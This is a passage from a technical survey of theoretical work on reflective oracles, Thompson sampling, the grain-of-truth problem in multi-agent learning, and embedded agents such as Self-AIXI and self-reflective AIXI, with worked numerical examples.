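The *effective horizon* $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of steps after which the remaining rewards have at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total discount weight. With a discount of 0.9, it is 22 steps for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 66 for $\varepsilon=0.001$. The sequence $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks towards zero, so the agent follows each new draw for longer.

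This commitment lets the agent carry out many-step plans. Suppose it assigns probability 1/10 to the hypothesis that a ten-step corridor ends in a reward, and under all its other hypotheses it should stay away. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would walk the whole corridor without interruption only once in ten billion attempts. If it commits to each hypothesis for 22 steps, it reaches the end on one draw in ten.

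Thompson sampling also overcomes a dogmatic prior. Suppose agent 1 in the matching-pennies example uses it, while agent 2 still always plays heads. Agent 1 draws $\nu$ with probability 10/11, in which case it keeps to its cycle. If half of its remaining belief is on the true environment, it draws that environment about once in 22 draws and then plays heads in every round. In the first round where the cycle has tails, it wins instead of losing, and this reward refutes $\nu$.

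### Why it becomes optimal

The proof compares the true environment $\mu$ with an environment $\rho$ that the agent is still likely to draw late in its life. By then, the hypotheses the agent still substantially believes make nearly the same predictions about what it will experience under its own policy. For a Bayesian agent, these predictions would not cover actions it never takes. A Thompson sampler, however, has some chance of following the optimal policy of each of these hypotheses.

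Suppose the belief in a hypothesis never falls below 0.1. The agent then follows the policy for that hypothesis on two draws in a row with a probability of at least 1/100. If $\mu$ and $\rho$ disagreed by 0.5 about the probability of some event under this policy, they would disagree by at least 0.005 about the agent's actual future. As the disagreement about the actual future tends to zero, so does the disagreement about the effects of the policy. Let $\pi_\mu^*$ and $\pi_\rho^*$ be the optimal policies for the two environments. Then

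$$V_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\;\approx\; V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*}\;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*}\;\approx\; V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}$$

The two approximations hold because each policy has nearly the same value in both environments, and the inequality holds because $\pi_\rho^*$ is optimal for $\rho$. The agent's policy is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment, even if the agent has drawn the wrong environment.

### The convergence theorem

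Leike and colleagues combine the single-agent result with reflective oracles to prove their main theorem, which applies to any multi-agent environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. If all agents follow policies that are computable with the oracle and asymptotically optimal in mean over the class of reflective environments, then for every positive epsilon, the probability that a given agent's policy is an epsilon-best response tends to 1.

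The game and the other agents' policies are all computable with the oracle, so each agent's subjective environment is in the class, and the agent's expected loss tends to zero. Losses cannot be negative, so a small expected loss makes a large loss improbable. If the expected loss is 0.001, the probability of losing 0.05 or more is at most 2%. With three agents, the probability that at least one of them loses that much is at most 6%. The probability that the agents are in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium therefore tends to 1.

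The theorem applies to Thompson samplers only if their policies are computable with the oracle. A policy depends only on the history, which does not record the hypothesis the agent drew. Wyeth and colleagues therefore rewrite the algorithm so that it infers the draw from the agent's own actions. For example, suppose the agent considered two hypotheses equally likely at its last draw, and the first recommends heads while the second recommends tails. If the agent has played heads since then, it must have drawn the first, so the rewritten policy continues with heads.

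If the oracle is limit computable, so are the policies. A single set of policies then works for every computable multi-agent environment, whether or not it is a repeated game. The agents do not need to know the rules, the number of other agents, or even that other agents exist.

Convergence is weaker here than in known games, where play almost surely stays close to equilibrium from some step on. Leike and colleagues' paper on Thompson sampling gives an example that amounts to an agent near a locked door. The agent can earn 1/2 per step by staying where it is, or spend two steps trying the door. The door never opens, but for every $k$ the agent has a hypothesis that it will open after step $k$. No finite experience rules out all of these hypotheses, so the agent tries the door infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time it goes on instead of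 turning back halfway.

### Untried actions and suitable priors

As usual for agents that learn from play, the equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. Thompson sampling explores only policies that are optimal under some hypothesis, and in some classes this is not enough to predict the effects of all other policies. Tor Lattimore's alternative, BayesExp, has phases in which the agent tries to gain as much information as possible. These phases teach the agent about policies it does not normally follow, but Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

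The theorem for Thompson samplers also restricts the prior. Leike and colleagues considered it unimportant that the Solomonoff weights $2^{-K(T)}$ sum to less than 1. That is true for Bayesian agents, which need only a dominant mixture, but a Thompson sampler has to draw a hypothesis using the weights themselves. If each draw had a 10% chance of running forever, the agent would have about a 65% chance of getting stuck within ten draws.

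Wyeth and colleagues therefore require a prior that is estimable and whose weights sum to 1. They considered using the oracle to complete each weight separately, but the results might not sum to 1. A machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loops can have any cutoff from 0.3 to 1, so three weights of 0.3 could each become 1 and sum to 3. The requirement excludes the usual Solomonoff weights, but many other priors meet it, such as one that gives the first machine on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on.

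### The cost of exploration

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With a discount of 0.9, a Bayesian agent that considers each of the 1,000 possibilities equally likely always plays the first machine. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 machines that pay nothing, on average, before it finds the best one. The number of machines can be arbitrarily large, so no single time bound holds for every environment. In the paper on Thompson sampling, Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes of environments.

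A designer can make exploration rarer by adding the Bayesian mixture to the hypotheses and giving it, say, 99% of the prior weight. The agent's belief in the mixture stays at 99%, so it follows the Bayes-optimal policy after 99% of draws. It explores after the other 1% and is still asymptotically optimal in mean.

Exploration can also do permanent harm. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a grim trigger cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects forever. Until that happens, it behaves exactly like an agent that always cooperates. Suppose a Thompson sampler gives the grim trigger a probability of 90% and unconditional cooperation 10%. Each draw has a 10% chance of leading the sampler to defect, so it will almost surely defect eventually. From then on it can get at most 1/4 per step, instead of the 3/4 from mutual cooperation. Its policy still counts as optimal, because always defecting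 is now its best response.

The grim trigger is a *trap*, a situation from which an agent cannot recover. In the paper on Thompson sampling, Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality gives agents no reason to avoid traps and even forces them to explore every one, since any trap might contain a large reward. A Bayesian agent with the same beliefs and a discount of 0.9 would cooperate with the grim trigger forever, because the likely loss from defecting outweighs the possible gain. The caution that keeps the dogmatic agents from reaching equilibrium in matching pennies is useful here.

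The paper rules out such losses by assuming *recoverability*. Roughly, an agent that has followed even the worst policy until step $t$ must be able to regain almost all the value by switching to the optimal policy, with a shortfall that tends to zero as $t$ grows. Under this assumption and mild conditions on the discount, a Thompson sampler's average reward per step approaches that of the best policy. But recoverability is a very strong assumption with a fixed discount such as 0.9, because the agent looks only a fixed distance ahead and the environment has to let it recover faster and faster.

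## What did the solution leave Cartesian, and what does it take for granted?

Leike and colleagues took their definitions of agent and environment from AIXI. Under these definitions, an agent receives a percept and chooses an action at every step, forever, even after falling into a trap that eliminates all its future reward. Reflective oracles allow an agent's hypotheses to include other agents as powerful as itself, but the agent is still outside the world that those hypotheses describe.

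### Where the boundary survives

In the 2016 definitions, as in AIXI's, the policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$ are two separate functions. The probability of the first two steps is the product

$$\pi(a_1)\;\nu(e_1\mid a_1)\;\pi(a_2\mid a_1e_1)\;\nu(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)$$

Any policy can meet any environment, because neither function restricts the other. The set-up contains five Cartesian assumptions:

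- The policy and the environment are independent of each other, so one can replace the policy and leave the environment as it was. On a real computer, a different program would also give off a different amount of heat, and other machines running the same program would behave differently too.
- The agent's actions are inputs to its hypotheses, which give them no probability. Leike and colleagues call the actions "only contextual". Suppose every robot in a warehouse runs the same program, which is either cautious or reckless. A robot that notices itself braking early has good evidence about the others, but its beliefs do not change, because they depend only on how well each hypothesis has predicted its percepts.
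- The channels are fixed in advance. The agent has a finite set of actions and a finite set of percepts, and every percept includes a reward. It does not have to find out which parts of the world are its sensors or where the reward comes from, and it maximizes whatever number arrives.
- Nothing in the environment can alter, overwrite or destroy the agent's program. The value formula assumes that the agent follows its policy at every future step.
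- The oracle is not part of the world. It takes up no space, answers in one step and never breaks down, and no other machine can detect that the agent is using it.

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. A reflective oracle allows the environment to contain other agents as clever as the agent itself, but the agent is still separate from the environment.

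When two agents interact, each is part of the other's environment. Agent 1's hypotheses include a world in which a crate falls on agent 2's processor at step 100 and agent 2's robot stands still from then on. Agent 1 cannot represent the same accident happening to itself. Its nearest hypothesis is that it sees a blank screen and gets no reward, while it goes on choosing actions that have no effect. This may be an adequate substitute for representing its own destruction, since an agent that expects no reward after the crate hits it will get out of the way.

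Damage that changes the agent's decisions is harder to represent. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware, making it act in ways it did not decide to. Suppose a detour around such a room earns a reward of 0.5, and crossing it earns 1 if the robot drives straight and 0 if it turns. If radiation makes the robot turn on 60% of its visits, crossing earns only 0.4 on average.

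The robot never learns to take the detour if its history records the actions it actually took. Its hypotheses predict a reward of 1 after driving straight on and 0 after turning, and every visit confirms this. Since the robot plans to drive straight on, it values crossing at 1 and keeps going back in, as Wyeth describes it, with the plan to behave properly this time. The theorem that an agent's value estimates converge to the truth does not apply, because it holds only if the agent's actions come from its policy. If the history recorded the intended actions instead, the fault would look like part of the environment, and the robot could learn to avoid the room.

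The boundary also helps an agent compare actions. To choose between two actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took the one it will reject. A hypothesis that accepts any action as input always gives a prediction for that case. An agent that predicted its own action with certainty would have to condition on an event of probability zero, and *Embedded Agency* points out that this means dividing by zero.

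### One prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Two robots run the same program with the same oracle, and each knows that the other is an exact copy. They play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, 3/4 each for mutual cooperation and 1/4 each for mutual defection. Defecting still earns each robot 1/4 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1/4.

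Each robot can work out in advance that its copy will defect, so it values cooperation at 0, the reward for cooperating with a defector. But two copies of a program that does not randomize must make the same choice in the same situation. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is worth three times as much.

If the comparison goes wrong, it does so when the robot varies its own action but holds the copy's policy fixed. In a multi-agent environment, the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the probabilities under each agent's policy. Wyeth and colleagues justify this by noting that the agents choose simultaneously. That is a good reason to treat their random draws as independent, but it doesn't settle whether a robot that considers cooperating should also assume that its copy cooperates.

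*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists this game among the situations that *decoupled* agents fail to capture. A decoupled agent treats its own policy as separate from the environment, even if the environment contains similar agents. Critics of such agents argue that the robot's copy will make the same decision as the robot, so the real choice is between 3/4 and 1/4.

Causal decision theorists defend the robot's decision to defect, because the copy is in another room and nothing the robot does now can affect it. Defecting raises the robot's reward by 1/4 whatever the copy does, from 3/4 to 1 if the copy cooperates and from 0 to 1/4 if it defects. But a programmer who writes one program for both robots should make it cooperate with certainty, because each robot's expected reward is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12 p$ if the program cooperates with probability $p$. On the causal view, this is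 a reason to install a program that cooperates, but it gives a robot that is already running no reason to cooperate.

*Embedded Agency* calls the problem contentious and ties it to where one draws the boundary around "yourself". An agent might think it controls both copies or only its own body. The paper considers the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and that this control falls off sharply for programs that are merely similar, but it leaves open how this would work. If the robot goes only by the probability $c$ that the other makes the same choice, cooperating is worth $\tfrac34c$ and defecting $1-\tfrac34c$, so it should cooperate if $c$ is above 2/3. But two strangers with the same upbringing may choose alike that often, and few people would say either controls the other.

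The robots defect because of the Cartesian way the question is posed, not because they use reflective oracles. A robot could instead ask the oracle to compare the outcome if both copies cooperate with the outcome if both defect. The comparison machine would output 1 with probability $(\tfrac34-\tfrac14+1)/2=\tfrac34$, and the robot would cooperate. This comparison needs a rule for which programs in the world count as copies. Identical source code is easy to recognise, but no program can determine in every case whether two differently written programs always do the same thing.

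### Knowing every consequence

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey written at MIRI, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call reflective oracles a very general solution to the grain-of-truth problem. They illustrate the difficulty with a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong, so no definite map can be accurate. A reflective oracle avoids this by randomizing. If the road can go left or right and the builders always choose the less likely direction, the map gives each direction a probability of 1/2, so neither is less likely. Demski and Garrabrant also approve of how the oracle lets one reason about agents like any other part of the environment, as machines that can query the oracle.

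The main reservation about the solution is that its agents, like AIXI, need unlimited processing power. They are therefore *logically omniscient*, meaning they know all the consequences of their beliefs. Suppose a ticket pays out if the decimal digit of π at position $10^{30}$ is 7. An agent with a reflective oracle can query it about a program that computes this digit and get the answer in one step. A real agent would have to run the program, which could take longer than it has, or treat the digit as random and give the ticket a one in ten chance of paying out. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of uncertainty *logical uncertainty*.

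Logical uncertainty also interferes with learning from ordinary observations. To update by Bayes' rule, an agent needs the probability of what it has just seen under each hypothesis. If a meteorologist has the right equations for the atmosphere but cannot solve them in time to forecast tomorrow's weather, that weather cannot change her confidence in the equations, because she does not know what they predicted. Reflective agents never have this problem, since the oracle supplies the probabilities.

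*Embedded Agency* argues that giving probabilities to mathematical statements and updating on each newly proved theorem fails to represent logical uncertainty, because no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, such as arithmetic. The beliefs keep swinging back and forth instead of settling on reasonable estimates.

*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016, lowers the standard of consistency. Bayesians traditionally require that nobody can offer an agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Someone who has proved more theorems than the agent has can always find such bets, so logical induction considers only bettors who work out their bets quickly. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements and requires that no such bettor can make unlimited profits while risking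 only a limited amount.

Suppose that each day the market sells a ticket that pays 1 if some remote digit of π is 7. As far as anyone knows, sevens come up one time in ten. If the price stayed at 0.05, someone who bought every ticket would gain about 50 in a thousand days, and the gains would grow without limit. The price therefore has to rise to about 0.1, and it stays there for digits that no bettor can compute in time.

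The market handles self-reference much as a reflective oracle does. Take the statement that this statement's own price today is below 1/2. If the price is below 1/2, the statement is true and everyone should buy it; otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the price approaches 1/2. A reflective oracle gives the contrary machine exactly 1/2 from the start, but no program can compute such an oracle, while the market's prices are computable.

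Logical induction is still far from practical. Its guarantees concern the long run, and it is a theory of belief that does not by itself choose actions. *Embedded Agency* calls it an early attempt at a counterpart to Solomonoff induction. Wyeth remarks that the best current proposals for making decisions along these lines promise to beat every heuristic that runs in polynomial time, but take exponential time to run.

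### Predicting actions without an oracle

Letting AIXI predict its own actions is the most direct way to remove part of the boundary. Wyeth and Hutter examine joint AIXI, an agent that applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts instead of treating the actions as inputs. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but according to Wyeth and Hutter, nobody had analysed it in detail.

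The agent has more computing power than its hypotheses, so possibly none of them describes the source of its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their test environment, each action is 0 or 1 and the percept always repeats it. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly, because the environment is one of its hypotheses. But for some action sequences, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. This follows from a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that Solomonoff induction can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence copies the one before.

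The fault arises because Solomonoff's mixture loses probability to programs that stop printing. At some steps, for instance, the mixture might give the correct percept a probability of 0.7, the wrong one 0.001, and no percept at all the remaining 0.299. Dividing the two percepts' probabilities by their sum raises the correct one's to 0.7/0.701, or more than 99.8%. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this correction the mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions. It is an open question whether the same is true of environments that involve chance.

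These results show that AIXI's usual guarantee fails for joint AIXI. They do not show that joint AIXI would behave badly, because its own policy might never produce the sequences that mislead it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that joint AIXI is probably not lower semicomputable, in which case its hypotheses might not include its interaction with even a simple environment.

Neither difficulty arises with a reflective oracle. Completion leaves no probability unassigned, and the agent's policy is in the same class as its hypotheses, so there is no need to treat its actions as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter write that reflective AIXI "neatly resolves the problems in this paper" and call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, mainly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, which suggests a way to approximate the agent. In their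 view, the serious limitation is again that the agent has unlimited computation. It is unclear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself, because it already knows every consequence of its beliefs and would gain nothing from faster reasoning.

This verdict is more favorable than the one in *Embedded Agency*, partly because the two papers use different tests. Wyeth and Hutter mainly ask whether an agent can learn when the same kind of process generates its actions and its percepts. An agent can pass this test while being unable to represent damage to its own processor. Wyeth and Hutter are also not neutral judges, since both co-wrote the 2025 paper on the grain-of-truth problem.

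*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a 2012 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, is at the other extreme. In its most radical version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and the universe can overwrite them like any others. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. *Embedded Agency* objects that the proposal defines an agent's intelligence through an imaginary designer who chooses, from outside the universe, which agent to put in it.

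### One oracle for everyone

Some multi-agent results depend more on a shared oracle than others. In a single round between agents that know each other's programs, different oracles can prevent the agents from playing an equilibrium only if the game has several, as in the two friends' choice of café. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so the agents play it even if their oracles differ.

Agents that learn about each other are more exposed, because each has a prior over the policies that machines can compute with its own oracle, and the other agent's policy may not be among them. According to *Embedded Agency*'s account of Bayesian learning, the agent would still predict nearly as well as any hypothesis in its prior. A hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million can beat the agent's total logarithmic score by at most $\ln 10^6$, or about 14. But this bound applies only to predictions,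 and the proof that the agents approach equilibrium no longer holds.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle. They do find it reasonable that people should model others as having roughly the same computing power as themselves. They also note that a chain of reasoning about what the other thinks must end somewhere, because brains are finite. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it ends.

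They think a single oracle makes sense for an agent that predicts its own behavior, since the agent can use it for beliefs about both itself and its environment. The environment need not use the oracle, as long as it belongs to the class. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share an oracle. A shared oracle would have to settle in advance every question that has several equally good answers, including those about games that nobody has ever played, whereas a culture settles only some of them, such as which side of the road to drive on.

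Software agents may have an advantage here, because the program that approximates a reflective oracle is deterministic. Two computers that run it for the same number of steps get the same estimates. Agents from one developer could therefore share an approximate oracle without communicating, but agents from rival developers could not rely on sharing one.

The Alignment Forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem* makes a sharper criticism. It considers the 2016 paper the most serious attempt on the problem up to that time, and credits reflective oracles with showing that the problem can be solved at all. But it calls the approach a kind of cheating, because the oracle selects an equilibrium for every possible game beforehand. Realistic agents would have to use limited substitutes for the oracle. There would probably be many of these, and nothing guarantees that agents using different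 ones would get along. The post argues that a realistic model should instead include some form of negotiation. It suggests one possible solution, which is to find a natural class of oracles such that any agent that can run with one can also run, at least approximately, with any other.

Another objection in the post is that reflective oracles may be useful only for reasoning about other agents. According to the post, the ability to deal with an environment more complex than oneself should be general, and success in games should be one result of it. Otherwise, AI systems could surpass humans in physics and engineering but fail miserably in games, which the post describes as unlikely. Later work on agents that predict themselves gives the oracle a use outside games, although the agent still has to model something as powerful as itself. The objection that no program can compute the oracle is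 the least important one, according to the post, because limited versions seem possible.

Its alternative is to let hypotheses be incomplete. One might specify that the second of two bits differs from the first without giving any probability to the first bit. An agent could then learn that its opponent never makes the same move three times running, even if it cannot predict the next move. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest *regret* in the worst case that its hypotheses allow, where regret is the shortfall from the best it could have done. The post calls these agents Bayes-Savage agents, after the statistician Leonard Savage. It outlines a research programme and does not prove that they reach equilibrium, whereas there is such a proof for agents that use reflective oracles.

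### What unlimited computation can isolate

An agent trying to predict another of equal power faces two obstacles. The prediction may take more computing time than the agent has, and it may contradict itself because the other agent can respond to it. Unlimited computing time removes only the first obstacle, so faster computers will not resolve the paradoxes of self-reference behind the second. A solution for agents with unlimited time shows what resolving those paradoxes requires, apart from any limits on computation.

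*Embedded Agency* defends idealization in general with a story about a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would never run on a real computer. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also matters for programs that do run, not to be run itself. Wyeth makes a similar case for studying embedded agents without limits on computation. Radiation that flips an agent's bits would be a problem however fast the agent could think, while a full theory of embedded agents with limited computation would come close to being a design for a superintelligent machine, which is a lot to ask of a theory.

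Both sources also describe how the defence could fail. *Embedded Agency* warns that what makes a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike what it is supposed to explain. For example, an agent with unlimited computation has no use for a calculator or a notebook, so a theory of such agents cannot explain why real ones need them. Wyeth worries about constructing a "theory of nothing", because every agent inside a universe with limited computation is itself limited. One could study what happens as computing power grows, but the answer might depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than its surroundings'.

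The idealization works as its defenders claim for the grain-of-truth problem, because neither the impossibility results of Nachbar and of Foster and Young nor the way around them depends on how fast the agents compute. But it is no reason to treat the agent's actions only as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter point out that machines with a reflective oracle can compute the probabilities of actions as well as percepts, so an agent's hypotheses could also describe its own behavior.

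## Can the same tools build an agent that models itself as part of the world?

Researchers have proposed three designs for agents that predict their own actions. Self-AIXI (2023) learns to predict its own behavior but keeps these predictions separate from its beliefs about the environment. Cole Wyeth's July 2025 proposal uses a single distribution for both and treats the agent's action as evidence about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025 by a team based mainly at Google, develops a general theory of such agents and of the games they play.

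### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans. To value its next action, it works out the best action at every later step of every possible future. *Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced, optimizes only the next action and predicts the rest. It has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, as AIXI does, and also a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which predicts the agent's own behavior. After the history $h$ it takes the action

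$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\, Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward in $\xi$ if the agent takes $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

Learning can make up for the missing plan. As the history fills with actions chosen by this rule, $\zeta$ learns that the agent improves on its predicted behavior at each step. The predicted future actions then include one step of planning, and optimizing the next action adds a second. If this continues, the agent in effect looks further and further ahead. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, similarly trains a policy to predict the results of its own search.

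Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's under certain conditions. One condition is that $\zeta$ comes to predict the agent correctly, so the class of policies behind $\zeta$ has to include $\pi_S$ itself. This is a grain-of-truth problem with only one agent. They assumed that such a class exists but did not give one.

Wyeth and colleagues supply it with a reflective oracle, applying their work on games. Both mixtures now range over everything that machines with the oracle can compute. This class contains $\pi_S$ because, as with reflective AIXI, one oracle query about a suitable machine settles the choice between actions $a$ and $b$. The machine picks a future step at random, with probability equal to that step's share of the discount weight, and simulates one future up to that step for each action. If the rewards there are $r_a$ and $r_b$, it outputs 1 with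 probability $(r_a-r_b+1)/2$. The machine never has to search a tree for the best plan, and with a discount of 0.9, the simulated futures are ten steps long on average.

### An agent that does not trust itself

The proof of convergence to AIXI needs another condition, which Catt and colleagues call "reasonable off-policy" and later work calls "sensibly off-policy". Roughly, the value that the agent would lose by behaving as its self-model predicts, instead of optimally, must not be much greater after an unusual action than after the actions it normally takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss may be at most about 11% greater on average.

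Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying for good is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI would jump in, because it plans to swim. If Self-AIXI's model of itself gives only a 40% chance that it would swim, Self-AIXI values jumping in at 0.4 and stays.

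If a wave washed the agent into the water, it would swim, since swimming is then worth 1 and sinking 0. The agent would update its self-model accordingly, and might jump on a later occasion. Without the wave, it never finds out how it would behave in the water.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for all reasonable classes of hypotheses, apart from a few exotic ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this. For any fixed number of planning steps, one can choose a universal machine and a computable environment so that an agent with the Solomonoff prior never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though its hypotheses include the truth. The proof builds on the dogmatic priors that can trap AIXI. It relies on an unfavorable choice of universal machine, so it does not show that Self-AIXI fails with every Solomonoff prior.

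The agent can avoid the trap by looking further ahead as it gets older. With two planning steps, the swimmer considers jumping and then swimming, so it jumps. If the number of planning steps grows without limit and the errors in the agent's calculations shrink to zero, its behavior becomes nearly optimal by its own beliefs, even without the extra condition.

But planning an action means assuming that one will be able to carry it out, so a robot controlled by AIXI keeps going back into the radioactive room, even though the radiation there often makes it turn. An agent that plans only one step ahead predicts its behavior inside the room from experience. It values crossing the room at 0.4, so it takes the detour, which earns 0.5. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be inherent trade-offs. An agent's distrust of its own future actions protects the robot but also keeps the swimmer on the island.

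Self-AIXI is still a decoupled agent. It updates its beliefs about policies using only its actions, and its beliefs about environments using only its percepts. If one of the identical warehouse robots notices itself braking early, it infers that it is cautious but doesn't change its beliefs about the other robots.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth calls his proposal "AEDT w.r.t. rOSI", which stands for action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction. He also uses the name *self-reflective AIXI*. The agent has a single mixture $\xi$ over machines with the oracle that output the whole sequence of actions and percepts. At step $t$ it takes the action

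$$a_t=\arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\!\left[\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\cdots \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\,a\right]$$

The agent conditions on its action as it would on an observation. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected outcome, given that one takes it, whereas causal decision theory considers only the action's effects. Suppose the warehouse robot thinks the shared program is equally likely to be cautious or reckless, and that cautious robots brake early 90% of the time and reckless ones 10%. When it considers braking early, its belief that the others are cautious rises from 50% to 90%.

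The rule uses only one-step lookahead and predicts all later actions from $\xi$. A machine with the oracle can carry out this rule using the same kind of comparison as for Self-AIXI. The agent's own behavior is therefore among its hypotheses, and its predictions converge to the truth along the history it produces.

Wyeth shows that the single mixture and Self-AIXI's pair of mixtures dominate each other, so they differ less than one might expect. A machine with the oracle can alternate between Self-AIXI's two mixtures to produce a whole history, so the single mixture dominates the pair. The single mixture's predictions of percepts form an environment in Self-AIXI's class, and its predictions of actions form a policy in that class, so the pair also dominates the single mixture. In Wyeth's view, the choice between them amounts to an initial bias, because Self-AIXI can approximately learn that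 it is part of its world and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. The bias can still matter early on, and for actions the agent never tries, since dominance gives no guarantee about those.

Wyeth also tried to replace the "reasonable off-policy" condition with a more transparent one. He claimed as a theorem that an agent acts almost optimally in a given deterministic environment if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own rule there. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and he doubts that it is true as stated. In the island example, suppose the swimmer is 99% sure that it will follow its rule, and that this means staying. Jumping would refute the hypothesis that it follows the rule, leaving only the other 1%. If the swimmer sinks in most of the remaining hypotheses, staying is the best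 choice by its own rule, so it was right to expect to follow that rule.

Wyeth finds it clumsy to build in self-trust by adjusting prior weights, and would prefer to give the agent logical statements about itself. He also has not analyzed games between copies of the agent, where he expects to want a cooperative oracle, whose answers are Pareto optimal for the players.

### Decoupled and embedded agents

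*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the distinction precise. A *decoupled Bayesian agent* has beliefs about environments, while an *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about *universes*. A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability of each action as well as each percept, and the embedded agent updates its beliefs on both. To choose an action, it predicts percepts from its mixture $\rho$, conditioning on the action it is considering. The *embedded best response* is the policy that maximizes value under these predictions with unlimited planning. The theory also covers agents that plan one step or $k$ steps ahead.

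A universe can be split into a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$. If the prior treats these two as independent, the embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. Any difference therefore comes from *coupled* priors, in which the agent's own policy carries information about its surroundings. The paper measures the coupling for a universe with prior weight $w(\lambda)$ by

$$S(\lambda)=\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

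If the warehouse robot is certain that all robots share one program, and gives the cautious and reckless programs weight 1/2 each, then $S=\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2\cdot1/2}=1$ bit. The standard bound on its total prediction loss is $\log_2(1/w(\lambda))=1$ bit, compared with 2 bits for a robot that has to learn about itself and the others separately. Averaged over the prior, a coupled mixture predicts at least as well as its decoupled counterpart, but it can predict worse in a universe where the agent is unlike the others.

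Simplicity favors coupling because two copies of a 100-bit program add little more than 100 bits to the description of a universe, while two unrelated programs of that size add 200. The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes is coupled whichever universal machine defines it, but the strength of the coupling between a particular pair of agents depends on the machine.

### The embedded grain-of-truth problem

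The 2016 and 2025 papers on reflective oracles solve the grain-of-truth problem for decoupled agents, whose hypotheses are environments. The embedded version of the problem requires a class of universes that contains every computable universe and every universe that results when embedded Bayesian agents with priors over the class act in a computable environment. The class should include only the uncomputable universes needed to meet this requirement.

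*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two solutions. One extends the earlier work by using the class of all universes that machines with a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains the universes in which embedded agents with unlimited planning interact.

The other solution introduces the *reflective universal inductor*, a universal mixture $\rho$ over machines that can query an oracle about $\rho$ itself. A machine gives the oracle a history, a bit and a threshold $p$, and the oracle answers whether $\rho$ gives that bit a probability above $p$ after that history. The oracle may randomize its answer only when the probability equals $p$. Such an inductor exists for every lower semicomputable prior with positive weights, but it may not be unique.

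| | Reflective oracle | Oracle of the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | Any machine that uses the oracle | One universal mixture over such machines |
| Probability of endless runs | Assigned to actual outputs | Left out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents can have different ones | All agents have the same one |
| Oracle calls | Unlimited | Limited for each output bit, with the limit set before the first call |
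| Planning | Unlimited | A finite number of steps, with approximate values |

Suppose a mixture gives heads a probability of 0.55 and tails 0.25, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to a machine that loops. The inductor's oracle must answer no when asked whether heads has a probability above 0.6. A reflective oracle may give either answer when asked the same about a machine that draws from this mixture, because it can assign the missing 0.2 to heads. This makes the inductor closer to Solomonoff's original theory, in which programs that loop contribute nothing to the forecast.

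This approach requires all agents to share a prior as well as an oracle. That is a stronger assumption than a shared oracle alone, which critics of reflective oracles already find hard to justify. The limit on oracle calls also excludes exact planning, though the inductor's class does include agents that plan further ahead and more accurately over time.

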